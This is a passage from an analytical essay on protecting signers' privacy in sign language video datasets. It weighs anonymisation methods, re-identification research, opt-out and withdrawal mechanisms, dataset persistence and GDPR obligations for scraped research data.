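The easiest measure is to leave out the account name, as the TikTok-SL-8 team did in its paper, or to replace it with a code. *Training Strategies for Isolated Sign Language Recognition* (Kvanchiani, Kraynov and colleagues, 2024) uses codes for SlovoExt, a dataset of 51,000 videos of single signs in Russian Sign Language. All 241 signers had agreed to take part. The dataset identifies each signer by a *hash*, a string of characters that a program computes from the original ID. The same ID always produces the same hash, so researchers can tell which videos show the same person without knowing that person's name.

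Nobody can reverse a good hash, but if the original ID is a public username and the builder used a standard formula without adding a secret, anyone can hash a list of usernames and look for matches. Even a well-made hash gives all of a person's videos the same ID, so anyone who recognises her in one can find the others. Hashing the ID also doesn't alter the footage, and Kvanchiani and colleagues acknowledge that someone could misuse their videos to identify people or conduct large-scale surveillance.

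For scraped video, removing usernames usually protects even less, because the video ID still leads to the account. The ID is part of the video's web address, so anyone can put it into the platform's standard address format, open the post and see who posted it, even if the username is hashed in the dataset.

Deleting the ID as well helps only if the captions' wording is hard to find. Captions in YouTube-ASL average about nine words, and two or three consecutive captions often form a unique phrase. If a search engine has indexed the transcript, or the uploader repeated the words in the description, an exact search can lead back to the post. A translation dataset can't drop its captions, because the model learns to produce them.

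Withholding usernames is still worth doing. It takes researchers almost no effort and stops people from looking someone up in the dataset by account name.

### What signers thought of filters

The next step is to alter the picture. Bragg, Koller and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Collection of Sign Language Datasets*, proposed that filters might encourage more people to contribute by making them more comfortable, and that the extra data might make up for whatever the filters destroyed. The team tested these two ideas separately.

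For the first half, 61 users of American Sign Language took part in a ten-minute web study. Thirty-four were deaf or hard of hearing, 25 were hearing and two gave another answer. Each participant signed HELLO to a webcam three times. They saw their ordinary picture the first time, and a filter turned the whole frame into flattened greyscale the second time. The third time, they appeared with a cartoon tiger's head that blew blue bubbles when they opened their mouths.

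The website did not record participants. After each version, the researchers asked them to imagine that it had and to say whether they would let three recipients use the video to develop apps that respond to signing: a Deaf advocacy group at a company, a Deaf Studies group at a university, and the general public through a website. The company and the university would keep the video internal.

| Filter | Company | University | Public website |
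|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 89% | 36% |
| Greyscale frame | 87% | 87% | 56% |
| Tiger face | 64% | 64% | 46% |

People's willingness to share depended more on who would receive the video than on the filter. Most would have given a company or university their unaltered video, and the tiger made them less willing, apparently because they doubted that the filtered video would be useful. One participant objected that "the face is used for contextualization of the sign". Filters increased willingness only for public release, where greyscale raised the number of willing people from 22 to 34. The team did not test that difference separately in its statistical model, and found no clear effect of greyscale across all three recipients.

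Participants' most common concern was misuse of the videos, for instance in memes or fake profiles (61%). Fewer worried about being recognised (39%), showing their surroundings (36%) or signing something personal (29%). A filter makes a video less attractive for a fake profile but doesn't prevent other misuse, so Bragg and colleagues also suggested watermarks and strict terms of use.

About two thirds of participants said that some change to the video would make them more willing to share it. Deaf and hard-of-hearing people most often wanted to be replaced by a cartoon character, and some commented that it should show facial expressions. Hearing people most often wanted their faces blurred.

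All these answers concern an imaginary donation, and everyone saw the filters in the same order. They also measure how protected people felt, which may differ from their actual protection. According to *AnonySIGN* (2021), a paper on replacing signers with synthetic people, neither greyscale nor an animated animal face makes a signer fully anonymous, and both make signing considerably harder to understand.

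### An early test on filtered video

To test the second half of the idea, Bragg and colleagues trained software to list the signs in German television weather forecasts. They trained it on less than seven hours of video of eight signers and tested it on a ninth. They applied the greyscale filter to either the face or the whole frame, and varied the amount of training data. The scores are error rates, which count wrong, missing and extra signs as a percentage of the signs in the correct answer.

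| Share of training sentences | No filter | Face filtered | Whole frame filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.6 | 54.4 | 54.9 |
| 75% | 45.7 | 50.0 | 51.1 |
| 100% | 43.0 | 43.7 | 48.9 |

With all the training data, filtering the face cost less than one point and filtering the whole frame cost about six.

In the web study, greyscale made about one and a half times as many people willing to share their videos publicly. In the experiment, one and a half times as much greyscale video gave an error rate of 51.1, compared with 50.6 for the smaller unfiltered set. This suggests that the extra contributors would roughly have made up for the filter's harm to accuracy. The paper reports a small gain from the larger greyscale set, but the gain appears only on the videos that the team used for tuning. Filtering just the face gave better results, but participants in the web study hadn't tried that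 filter.

These model results are now mainly of historical interest. The software made more than four errors for every ten signs even without a filter, and YouTube-ASL alone has over a hundred times as much video. The evidence on willingness is probably less outdated, since it doesn't depend on the software.

Bragg and colleagues also suggested scrambling the pixels so that a person couldn't watch the video but a computer could still learn from it. This would deter casual viewers. But if a scrambled file keeps everything a translation system needs, it probably also keeps what software needs to identify the signer.

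### Training on blurred faces

Four years later, Rust and colleagues tried face blurring on a much larger scale. They first trained a model on blurred video with 90% of the picture hidden, so that it learned to fill in the missing parts. This stage needs no captions. They then trained it to translate using a smaller captioned collection, whose signers can agree to show their faces. The method can therefore use large amounts of blurred web video without losing facial grammar altogether.

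To measure how much blurring reduces performance, the team trained four versions of the model on DailyMoth-70h, its licensed recordings of one news presenter, and tested all of them on unblurred video.

| First stage | Translation stage | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Unblurred | Unblurred | 28.8 |
| Unblurred | Blurred | 28.1 |
| Blurred | Unblurred | 28.2 |
| Blurred | Blurred | 27.5 |

Blurring at both stages lowered the score by 1.3 points, and blurring only at the first lowered it by 0.6. In a separate experiment on How2Sign, the team's best system set a record in 2024 with 15.5 BLEU, even though every face was blurred. That was about three points above Google's earlier landmark-based system, but the two systems differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of blurring.

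The small losses are encouraging, but they come from one signer reading the news. BLEU is based on matching words and phrases, so a system that turned a question into a statement might score almost as well. Rust and colleagues did not examine which kinds of meaning the blurred versions lost. They note that some signs differ only in the shape of the mouth, and that a model may or may not work out the right one from context. The loss could be greater in conversation, where people ask more questions.

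Blurring hides the face from strangers and ordinary face-recognition software, but it leaves the signer's build, clothes, room and movements, and any voice on the soundtrack, unchanged. It also protects only the blurred copy. Meta's team blurred its own copy of YouTube-ASL, which should keep faces out of the trained model, but anyone with the list of video IDs can still watch the clear originals on YouTube. A dataset builder who releases only IDs can't offer blurring as a protection, because each user decides whether to apply it.

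Rust and colleagues say that their blurring method gives no formal guarantee of privacy and that nobody should rely on it in sensitive or high-stakes uses. They contrast it with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much the result of a computation can depend on one person's data. Differential privacy usually makes the model less accurate.

### Pose landmarks

Reducing a video to pose landmarks removes the picture, including the signer's skin, hair, clothes and room. Researchers have often regarded this as enough to anonymise the signer. Moryossef, Tsochantaridis and colleagues, in *Evaluating the immediate applicability of pose estimation for sign language recognition*, called skeleton poses "person-independent" and "privacy-preserving", and Google's YouTube-ASL team described its landmarks as a form of anonymisation.

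The software that Google used estimates 532 points in each frame. Uthus and colleagues kept 85 of them: 21 on each hand, six for the shoulders, elbows and hips, and 37 tracing the eyes, eyebrows, lips and outline of the face. They chose these points using their knowledge of sign languages and dropped the others as redundant or unnecessary for understanding signing. They also scaled each clip to a standard size, which hides how large the signer appeared on screen but leaves much of the shape of the face.

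Rust and colleagues argue that landmarks don't offer meaningful privacy, because enough accurate facial points are essentially a scan of the shape of someone's face. Using fewer points or adding random errors would make the scan less useful for identification but would also remove more of the language. YouTube-ASL uses 37 points, far fewer than the software's full set, but neither team measured how well those points identify a person.

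In April 2026, Chen and Lin warned users of their SignDATA toolkit that poses are no "guarantee of privacy preservation". They cited the argument by Rust and colleagues and did not run an identification experiment, so their paper adds no new evidence.

Motion capture can record signing without ordinary video. For 3D-LEX, Ranum and colleagues recorded the signers' bodies with reflective markers, their hands with sensor gloves and their facial expressions with a phone app that turns them into numbers. These recordings contain no photographs for a recipient to recognise or repost. But motion capture measures movement more precisely than software can estimate it from a video, which may make a person's way of moving easier to recognise. There were also only five signers, and the paper lists each one's primary language, so a colleague could easily identify the only one who grew up with American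 Sign Language.

### Recognising people by how they move

Deaf viewers can recognise signers they know even when they see only moving dots. For *Person Identification Based on Sign Language Motion*, Bigand, Prigent and Braffort (2020) recorded four people using French Sign Language and showed viewers only dots marking points on the signers' bodies. The viewers identified familiar signers more often than chance.

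In *Person Identification from Pose Estimates in Sign Language*, Battisti describes a similar study with skeletons that software extracted from ordinary video. Users of Swiss German Sign Language tried to identify the signers and judge how well they signed. The findings challenge the assumption that pose estimates are anonymous.

Software can also recognise signers by their movement, without facial details. *Machine Learning of Motion Statistics Reveals the Kinematic Signature of the Identity* (Bigand, Prigent and colleagues, 2021) used recordings of six deaf native signers describing pictures. The signers wore markers on the head, torso, arms and hands, but none on the fingers or facial features. A program used five seconds of signing to calculate simple statistics, such as how much each marker moved and which parts of the body sped up together. It learned from 23 clips of each person and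 was then tested on identifying the signer in another clip.

The program identified signers correctly 95.1% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. Accuracy did not change when the researchers adjusted the recordings to make everyone the same size. It fell to 93.8% when they gave everyone the same body proportions, and to 86.8% when they gave everyone the same average posture. The program therefore recognised these signers mostly by how they moved, which is hard to disguise without changing the signing.

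The study used laboratory recordings of only six people. The team also chose the settings that gave the highest accuracy on the same clips it used for its final results, so the reported accuracy is probably somewhat too high.

Moryossef, Sant and Jiang (2024), in *Pose-Based Sign Language Appearance Transfer*, tested a larger group using poses from ordinary video of single Turkish signs. Their stated chance rate of 3.23% implies 31 signers. They also tried to disguise the poses. Each clip starts with the signer at rest, so their program subtracts that resting pose from every frame and adds either someone else's resting pose or a pose averaged from about 50 million frames. This changes the body and face but leaves the hands alone to keep their movement natural.

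| Poses used for training and testing | Signer identified | Sign recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.2% | 81.0% |
| Average body | 65.3% | 64.5% |
| Other people's bodies | 52.2% | 57.3% |

The disguise helped, but the software still picked the right person about 16 times as often as chance. Training a model on a mixture of original and disguised poses avoided some of the loss in sign recognition. That model recognised 76.8% of signs in clips with other people's bodies, about four points below the best result.

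The identification figures may well be too low. Moryossef and colleagues took a network trained to recognise signs and retrained only its last layer to identify the signer. Software built specifically to identify people would probably do better.

A more ambitious approach is to disguise the movement itself, much as a radio producer might alter the voice of an anonymous witness. *Synthesis for the Kinematic Control of Identity in Sign Language* (Bigand, Prigent and Braffort, 2022) presents a program that alters the movement statistics thought to reveal the signer. A French news outlet that publishes in sign language has asked for tools that would let people testify anonymously. To be useful, such a program would have to stop both friends and software from recognising the signer while keeping the signing easy to follow.

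### Replacing the signer with a synthetic person

Another method uses software to estimate the original signer's pose, then generate a realistic video of a different-looking person making the same movements. *AnonySIGN* presented this as a way to anonymise sign language video, which earlier researchers had thought impossible because viewers need to see the face and hands.

A synthetic signer looks much less like the original person than a blurred video does, but may be no harder to identify. Moryossef and colleagues point out that a synthetic video reproduces everything in the pose it was made from, so it hides no more than the pose does. Software that works badly may be an exception, but only because it loses some of the signing.

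Disguising a signer often loses some of the signing. Moryossef and colleagues report that cartoon versions often miss facial expressions and handshapes, and Rust and colleagues cite research in which signers struggled to understand disguised video. Image quality is improving, but *SignMimic* (September 2026), which transfers signing from one person to another, still produces flaws such as "breathing", an unnatural pulsing from frame to frame. It leaves consent, watermarks and checks for bias to future work. It was designed to generate good signing, so it is weak evidence about whether viewers could recognise the person who supplied the movements.

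Replacing signers with synthetic bodies may already be possible without making video much less useful for training translation systems, as the VTaMo team found with How2Sign. But the synthetic bodies kept the original movements, so they presumably also kept much of what makes the signers recognisable.

Replacing a signer's face also means choosing a new one. Bragg and colleagues suggested using one volunteer's face for a whole dataset, but that volunteer would then appear to sign every sentence, including other people's insults, confessions and political opinions. An invented face seems better, provided it doesn't resemble a real signer.

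The strongest measure would be to describe each sign in writing and generate a new video from the descriptions. Moryossef and colleagues proposed this but did not test it. It would remove the signer's appearance, rhythm and way of moving, and keep only her choice of signs, as a transcript does for speech. It would also lose any grammar the descriptions missed, which is a serious drawback because even trained linguists find some signing hard to write down.

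### How a few facts narrow the search

Even a perfect transcript leaves clues to the signer's identity. She may use a regional sign, mention her grandchildren or describe the school she attended. Together, these details can quickly narrow down who she is, even though none identifies her on its own.

Suppose a dataset has 2,519 signers, one for each channel in YouTube-ASL, and a viewer works out a signer's region, gender and age band. With 50 regions, two genders and four age bands, there are 50 × 2 × 4 = 400 combinations. If the signers are evenly spread, each combination has 2,519 ÷ 400, or about six people.

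Some of these facts may still be detectable after the picture is removed. Bigand and colleagues cite earlier research in which viewers judged a person's gender from moving dots, and other work suggesting that signing speed may reveal something about age.

With only six candidates, movement could help identify the signer. The 2021 motion-capture study also had six people, and software chose the right one 95% of the time. Someone who found other videos of all six candidates could try the same comparison, though accuracy would probably be lower with ordinary web footage. A deaf viewer from the same region might already know all six women and recognise the signer without software.

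Real signers are not spread evenly across regions. Once a viewer had worked out a signer's gender and age, about 31 people would remain in a region with a tenth of all signers, but only one in a region with eight signers. There may also be many more signers than channels. With 5,000 signers, the average group would have 12 or 13 people. The average is a poor guide to any one person's risk, because people from small places or with unusual lives are much easier to find.

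### What a dataset builder can honestly claim

None of these measures has been shown to make a signer anonymous in the ordinary sense that nobody could reasonably identify her. The legal test for anonymity is different. The measures protect signers to different degrees, and a dataset builder can describe that protection accurately.

| Measure | A fair description |
|---|---|
| Withheld or hashed usernames | The files don't list account names, but a video ID or a searchable caption may lead to them |
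| Blurred faces | Strangers can't see the face in this copy, but people who know the signer may recognise her |
| Pose landmarks | The files contain no picture, but the shape of the face and the movements may identify the signer |
| Synthetic signer | Viewers see someone else's face, but the movements may still identify the original signer |
| Written description and new video | The signer's appearance and movements should disappear, but her choice of signs and her stories remain, and the method needs testing |

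The last four descriptions apply only if the builder also removes the video IDs and any captions that lead back to the original post. Removing these makes it harder for other researchers to check the data, and harder to delete someone's clips later.

A builder who wants to claim more could test the disguise before release. Using clips from signers who have consented, the team could show the disguised versions to the signers' friends and colleagues, run identification software on the same clips, and publish how often each identified the signer alongside the translation score. Signers deciding whether to take part would then know how likely they are to be recognised.

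## Can people refuse in advance or withdraw later?

No disguise reliably hides a signer, so it matters more whether she can keep her videos out of a dataset or remove them later. Google's YouTube-ASL team relied partly on withdrawal. It released only video IDs so that deleting a video from YouTube would also remove it from the dataset. Anyone who thinks posting publicly is enough permission should want at least one of these options to work, because otherwise a single upload commits the signer permanently.

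### Refusing before collection

A website's administrators can refuse automated collection with a file called robots.txt, which specifies the pages that visiting programs may open. The file can name particular programs, such as OpenAI's GPTBot or the CCBot of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. It works only if those programs are built to follow it. Only the administrators can edit the file, so a signer on TikTok can't add a rule for her own account. She can put a copyright notice in the description or a watermark on the picture, or she can make the video private and lose her audience.

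Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, looked for such refusals in CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion captioned images from the DataComp project. It contains no video, but its builders released it as a list of web addresses, which works much like a video-ID release. The team examined a 1% sample, keeping only images that it could still download and that had English captions. About 1.22 million of these, or 2.6%, had some copyright notice, which suggests at least 122 million in the full collection.

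Most of the notices were in the image files' metadata, where a viewer wouldn't see them. A collector who checked only the captions would have found about 8% of them. Watermarks were more common, appearing on 106 of 955 images that the researchers checked by hand. The best of four software detectors missed about 40% of the watermarks, and about half of the images it flagged had none.

Lee and colleagues also read the terms of the 50 web domains that supplied the most images. About 60% of the images from those domains came from sites that prohibit scraping. The 50 domains supplied about 45% of the images examined, so the prohibitions cover at least a quarter of the total. This figure is rough because many addresses belong to hosting services whose terms may differ from those of the website that displayed the image.

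Refusals can also come too late. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, yet the sites behind about 314,000 of the images in a smaller sample now block its crawler, CCBot, completely. Lee and colleagues suspect that the sites added the block after Common Crawl had archived them. People who download CommonPool today use software that doesn't identify itself as CCBot, so the block doesn't stop them. A signer who writes "no AI training" under her video this year likewise won't affect a list of video IDs published in 2023.

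The researchers recommend asking people to opt in, partly because many don't know that scraping happens and so can't opt out. I think this is right for individuals, although a shared opt-out signal would still be better than the current mix of notices, which collectors mostly ignore.

### YouTube's setting for AI training

YouTube has an opt-in setting for training by outside companies. According to *Your content & third-party training*, the setting is off unless a channel owner turns it on. The owner can allow every third-party company or choose from a list, and can change this choice at any time, though the public record may take a week to update. YouTube may share a video with a company only if all other rights holders have also agreed. YouTube doesn't arrange payment, and it warns that it can't control what a company does with the videos.

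YouTube's setting for third-party AI training doesn't clearly cover academic datasets. YouTube describes it as a choice about companies that build AI models. The Decoder's *YouTube's new controls let creators decide if AI can train* lists 17 organisations, including Adobe, Meta and OpenAI, but no university. YouTube's general ban on unauthorised scraping applies whatever the creator chooses. The setting covers only third parties, so creators can't use it to refuse a project by Google itself, such as YouTube-ASL.

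An academic team could still respect the setting voluntarily. Google lets anyone look up a video's training status without logging in, so a short program could check all 11,093 videos in YouTube-ASL. Most would probably be "no", since that is the default, and the team couldn't tell a creator who objects from one who has never opened the settings page. A team that treats silence as refusal could exclude every "no", but the setting is less useful to a team that wants to exclude only people who object. A "yes" also comes from the channel owner, who may not be the person signing.

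### What deletion leaves behind

If a signer deletes a video that is in YouTube-ASL, people can no longer download it, but its ID stays on the dataset's list and on the list for YouTube-SL-25, which includes all of YouTube-ASL. Research groups that downloaded the video earlier still have it, and nobody tells them that she deleted it.

Any pose landmarks that those groups extracted also remain. Hong and Košecká extracted landmarks from five datasets, including YouTube-ASL, and plan to release their code, data and trained models so that others can repeat their experiments. The data will probably include the landmarks, which would let new users study the signer's movements without visiting YouTube.

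The most dependable way to remove a video's influence from a trained model is to retrain the model without it. This is fairly cheap for a small model. Hong and Košecká's full training took about 41 to 65 hours on one processor, or $82 to $130 at the rental price of $2 an hour assumed earlier. Repeating Meta's longest run on blurred video would cost around $43,000 at the same price. Cost is therefore a serious obstacle for some models, but for others the main problem is that the researchers don't know anyone has withdrawn.

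Deleting a video is also a drastic way to leave a dataset. In their datasheet, a standard questionnaire about how a dataset was made, Uthus and colleagues answer the question about revoking consent by saying that a video becomes unavailable once the user removes it. A teacher who wants to keep her lessons on YouTube but remove them from YouTube-ASL could write to the researchers, who say they may update the list but don't promise to remove videos on request. They also state that they didn't notify the people in the videos and that the project had no ethics review.

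### How quickly videos disappear

If a dataset loses 5% of its remaining videos each year, about 77% (0.95⁵) are left after five years. For YouTube-ASL, that would be about 8,600 of the original 11,093 videos.

Some of the best measurements of how many clips go offline come from Kinetics, DeepMind's set of YouTube clips of human actions. Smaira, Carreira and colleagues (2020), in *A Short Note on the Kinetics-700-2020 Human Action Dataset*, counted how many clips were still online. *MoViNets* (2021), a paper on video recognition, put the loss at about 4% a year, which would leave 82% after five years. The figures for sign language datasets vary more, and so does what each team counted.

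| Dataset and year of release | Year reported | Still obtainable | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics-400 training clips, 2017 | 2020 | 220,033 of 246,245 (89%) | Smaira and colleagues |
| OpenASL sentences, 2022 | 2026 | 94,225 of 98,420 (96%) | Hong and Košecká |
| YouTube-ASL videos, 2023 | 2026 | 10,709 of 11,093 (97%) | Hong and Košecká |
| American videos added by YouTube-SL-25, 2024 | 2026 | 5,325 of 6,015 (89%) | Hong and Košecká |

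On these figures, YouTube-ASL has lost only about 1% of its videos a year since its release, while the videos added by YouTube-SL-25 have disappeared at close to the assumed 5%. But *SignRAG* (2026) reports much lower availability for YouTube-ASL. It obtained 434,953 of 530,161 sentence-level samples, or 82%, and attributed the shortfall to dead links. Some of the difference may come from counting sentences instead of videos, since losing a few long videos removes many sentences. Downloads can also fail for other reasons, so the higher availability figure is probably closer to the share of videos still online.

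These figures don't measure how many people withdrew from research. Uploaders close accounts and delete old videos, and platforms also remove videos. Hardly any uploaders could have known that their videos were in a dataset.

Deleting a Kinetics video from YouTube doesn't stop new downloads of it. *Human Activity Recognition in an Open World* (2022) points readers to a torrent and a hosted repository that are much more complete than what is left on YouTube, and its own experiments used the repository. DeepMind also replaced lost clips with new ones from other people's videos, for the 123 types of action that had the fewest clips.

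### Withdrawn datasets that stayed in use

Even withdrawing a whole dataset may not stop people from using it. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) examined 946 papers that cited at least one of three datasets of faces and people. The creators of two of these datasets had taken them offline in 2019 after criticism. These were Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of face images, and DukeMTMC, surveillance footage of people on Duke University's campus.

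In a sample of about a fifth of the relevant papers, the team found 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives in papers published in 2020, and 73 uses of DukeMTMC or its derivatives. If the sample is representative, the totals for that year were about 270 and 365. The true numbers could be higher, because the team couldn't find every derivative.

The original MS-Celeb-1M was still available from two archives, and 20 code repositories still offered models trained on it. The original DukeMTMC seemed to be gone, but two derived datasets still contained its images. Derived datasets can also expose people in new ways. The team found versions of the three datasets that added labels for gender, race or "attractiveness", and one that put masks on faces to help software recognise people who cover theirs.

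Some users may not have realised that they should stop using the datasets. Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M because "the research challenge is over". A creator of DukeMTMC apologised for breaking ethics board guidelines, but the apology did not appear on the dataset's official page, which had stopped working. The licences had also disappeared from the official sites, including the MS-Celeb-1M licence that banned redistribution.

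Newer evidence is more limited. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four GitHub projects using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with Peng and colleagues' earlier count of 21. Use may well have fallen, but the later team relied on general web searches and could easily have missed some projects. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) reports that withdrawn datasets still commonly appear in published papers. It cites a study of six prominent withdrawals in which three datasets, including the one of people documenting their gender transitions, came down without a stated reason.

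*Multimodal datasets* (2021), an audit of the image collection LAION-400M, argues that withdrawing a dataset does little about the underlying problems and makes it harder for outsiders to examine the data. This is a good reason to let auditors see a withdrawn dataset under supervision, but it does little to justify keeping a person's video public after she has asked for its removal.

### The cost to researchers

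Researchers have a legitimate reason to want data that doesn't change. If two teams test their systems on different videos, the better score may come from an easier set. Uthus and colleagues therefore gave YouTube-ASL no fixed test set and advised against using it to compare models over time. The MoViNets team likewise had difficulty comparing its results on the remaining Kinetics clips with older results.

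Losing training videos usually matters less. When Smaira and colleagues cut the training clips for each Kinetics action from 600 to 500, accuracy on the test clips fell from 56.8% to 54.0%. If a translation dataset lost a few per cent of its videos to removal requests, models trained on it would probably perform almost as well, unless most of the requests came from signers of a poorly represented language or dialect.

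This suggests building the test set from videos of people who have agreed to long-term use, and letting the training set shrink. Uthus and colleagues did roughly this by testing on How2Sign, whose signers had consented. Hong and Košecká instead set aside 151 YouTube-ASL videos as one of their test sets. At a 5% yearly loss, seven or eight of those would disappear in the first year.

### Making removal work

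Controlled access makes removal much easier because the distributor knows who has the data. BOBSL, the dataset of BBC interpreters, is the clearest example in sign language research because every research group signs a deletion form. An interpreter's request could therefore reach every approved group if the distributor accepted it and passed it on. However, the form does not guarantee that groups will retrain their models.

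Controlled access can limit research. The SignRAG researchers report that they couldn't test their method on BOBSL's roughly 1.2 million sentences because the dataset was unavailable to them. Smaller groups may find the paperwork harder than large companies do. But the alternative is a public list that anyone can copy anonymously, and *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020), a survey of how researchers build and use datasets, describes controlling data after an open release as nearly impossible.

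A custodian could handle requests after the original researchers have moved on. It would remove clips, tell registered users to delete their copies and check that they did. Princeton CITP's *How the National AI Research Resource can steward the datasets it hosts* proposes a similar role for a planned American research facility. Money is the main difficulty. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* predicts that independent custodians will struggle for funding and recognition, and dataset creators told Peng and colleagues that their work was already undervalued. Funders could include the cost of handling several years of removal requests in the original grant.

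Versioned releases would reduce the conflict with reproducibility. A custodian could publish a new version once a year without the withdrawn videos, and researchers could state which version they used. If versions aren't clearly labelled, small differences between them can go unnoticed. The Benchmark Data Repositories paper describes how several versions of Iris, a famous dataset of flower measurements, circulated for years before anyone realised that results on them weren't always comparable.

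New editions also create a privacy risk, because anyone with both the old and new lists can compare them and see which videos people wanted removed. A custodian could make the comparison less revealing by removing some other videos at the same time, and should in any case require users to destroy the old edition.

A contact address is the easiest measure to provide, and every dataset should have one. It should accept messages in sign language, and it should belong to an institution because researchers change jobs. Uploaders can prove who they are by replying from their account, but a pupil who appears in a teacher's video can't do that. She might have to send a photograph of her face to people she doesn't trust. A custodian could compare the photograph with the video and then delete the photograph.

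### People who never learn of the dataset

People who have never heard of a dataset can withdraw from it only by accident, by deleting a video for some other reason. Deleting the video prevents some future downloads but doesn't remove existing copies. So even when a scraped dataset formally allows withdrawal, most people in it have little practical chance to withdraw.

Builders could offer a page where people enter a channel name to see whether a dataset includes it, but people would need to know the page existed. Writing to every channel would work better. By the earlier estimate, sending two messages per channel for YouTube-ASL would take about 630 hours, and a single notice that needs no reply would take less. If builders sent the notice before releasing the dataset, they could remove people who objected while no outside group had copies.

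A notice to the channel would still not reach many of the people who had no say in the original post. The pupil would hear about it only if her teacher passed it on, and an interpreter might have lost touch with the organisation that filmed her. People also can't use any legal right to erasure or objection until they know that someone has their video.

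## What privacy and biometric law requires

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) provides the rights to erasure and objection. It also determines whether researchers may collect the videos at all, and it doesn't exempt information just because it is public. Suppose a public university in an EU country downloads 5,000 signing videos from 1,500 public TikTok and YouTube accounts to train a translation system, and then plans to publish the list of video IDs.

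Much of the guidance on research datasets like these is new. In 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, drafted guidelines on scientific research, anonymisation and scraping, and issued all three for public consultation. Their wording may change, and they don't bind the courts.

### Why a face is personal data without a name

The GDPR covers information about any living person who is identified or identifiable. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), identifying someone means distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, even without a name. If only one person on a street is wearing a black suit and walking a dog, that description identifies them. A clear view of a signer's face identifies them far more reliably, so the university's videos are personal data. The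 video IDs almost certainly are too, because they lead back to the signer.

Pose landmarks are harder to classify. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another, depending on the means each is reasonably likely to use to identify people. Data can be anonymous if the chance of identification is insignificant, even if it isn't zero. The university can match the landmarks to the videos on its own server, so they are personal data for the university. A company that received only the landmarks could argue that it has no means of identifying anyone that it is reasonably likely to use.

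That argument would probably fail if anyone could download the landmarks. The EDPB asks whether someone could isolate one person's records, link them to other data or infer things about that person from them. Detailed records are the most vulnerable, and landmarks describe dozens of points in every frame. In the Turkish experiment described earlier, software still identified the signer in about half of the clips after the researchers disguised the poses. The EDPB's list of people who might identify someone includes friends, colleagues, journalists and criminals. A licence that forbids identification helps only a little, because the EDPB treats contract terms as a supplement to technical protection.

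In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, with a definition of personal data that would have helped recipients. Jones Day's *EU Digital Omnibus* (2025) explains that information would be personal data only if its current holder could identify the person. The EDPB objected to this definition. The EU governments' compromise text of 21 May 2026 drops it and two of the Commission's other main GDPR reforms, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). An earlier compromise had also removed a new definition of scientific research, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by the digital rights group EDRi. In June, the governments were still negotiating the GDPR amendments in the Council. Unless the EU adopts some version of them, the university has to follow the GDPR as it stands.

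### Who is responsible

The GDPR places most duties on the *controller*, the body that decides why and how to use the data. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), the controller is normally the university rather than the individual researcher. If two universities write the research plan together, they are usually joint controllers, and a person in the videos can exercise their rights against either. Funding the project does not by itself make an organisation a controller.

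Anyone who later downloads the dataset for their own project becomes the controller for that use and needs their own legal justification. The university generally isn't responsible for what they do, but it must justify its own decision to publish. This division of responsibility is reasonable but hard on the signer. If 20 groups have copies, she may have to write to all 20, and there may be no list of them.

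Research groups outside the EU may not have to comply with the GDPR, which applies to them if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. Whether collecting videos to train a translation model counts as monitoring is debatable. In October 2025 a British tribunal held that the UK's version of the law applied to Clearview AI, an American company that scraped billions of photographs for a face-search service. But Clearview's customers use the service to find out about particular people, which is much closer to monitoring than translation is.

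### Consent, public task and legitimate interests

The university also needs one of the legal bases listed in Article 6 of the GDPR. It can rely on consent only if it asks people for it; otherwise, it needs another basis. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) state that people do not consent to scraping by putting their data on an open web page. The absence of a robots.txt file does not amount to consent either.

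A public university would normally rely on *public task* as its legal basis, which requires a national or EU law that gives the university the job of doing research. The EDPB's examples include laws from Finland, France and Sweden. The law doesn't have to mention sign language or scraping, but the university must show that using these videos is necessary and proportionate.

A company or private institute would more likely rely on *legitimate interests*, which public authorities can't use for their official tasks. It has to identify a lawful and specific interest, show that it needs the personal data, and weigh its interest against the interests of the people in the videos. Building a translator for deaf people is a legitimate aim, and the EDPB gives genuine research considerable weight even when a company does it for profit.

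Showing that the data is necessary may be more difficult. It isn't necessary if the organisation could achieve its purpose equally well with less intrusion. Recruiting signers is less intrusive, but current consented datasets have far fewer people and less variety. Blurring the faces is a more immediate option, since it lowered the BLEU score by only 1.3 points in the experiment on one news presenter. An organisation that kept every face visible would need to explain why it couldn't accept that loss, perhaps by showing that blurring removed more meaning than the score reflects.

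The last step, the balancing test, considers what people could reasonably expect, much as contextual integrity does. The EDPB thinks people are more likely to expect reuse if they made the material visible to everyone themselves. But if a platform blocks scrapers and expressly rejects the use of its users' data for AI development, the EDPB says those users can't reasonably expect scraping for that purpose. YouTube's setting for third-party training is off by default, which also suggests that its users wouldn't reasonably expect this kind of reuse.

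Safeguards can determine whether a developer can rely on legitimate interests. In another of the board's examples, a company can't rely on them when it collects public voice recordings to build and sell a voice generator and does nothing to protect the data or prevent misuse. A developer of signing avatars who took no precautions would be in much the same position. Developers would have a much better case if their system produced only text and they removed names from captions and tested for memorisation.

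These scraping guidelines apply to private organisations that train generative AI, so they are only indirect guidance for a public university. France's regulator, the CNIL, gave AI developers similar advice in June 2025. It accepts that legitimate interests can justify scraping, but expects developers to decide beforehand what data they need, delete anything irrelevant and avoid sites that object through robots.txt or similar measures.

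### What people must be told

Under Article 14 of the GDPR, an organisation that gets personal data from somewhere other than the person concerned must inform that person, normally within a month. The notice has to explain who holds the data, where it came from, why and on what legal basis the organisation is using it, and how to object. This duty applies even if the organisation doesn't need consent.

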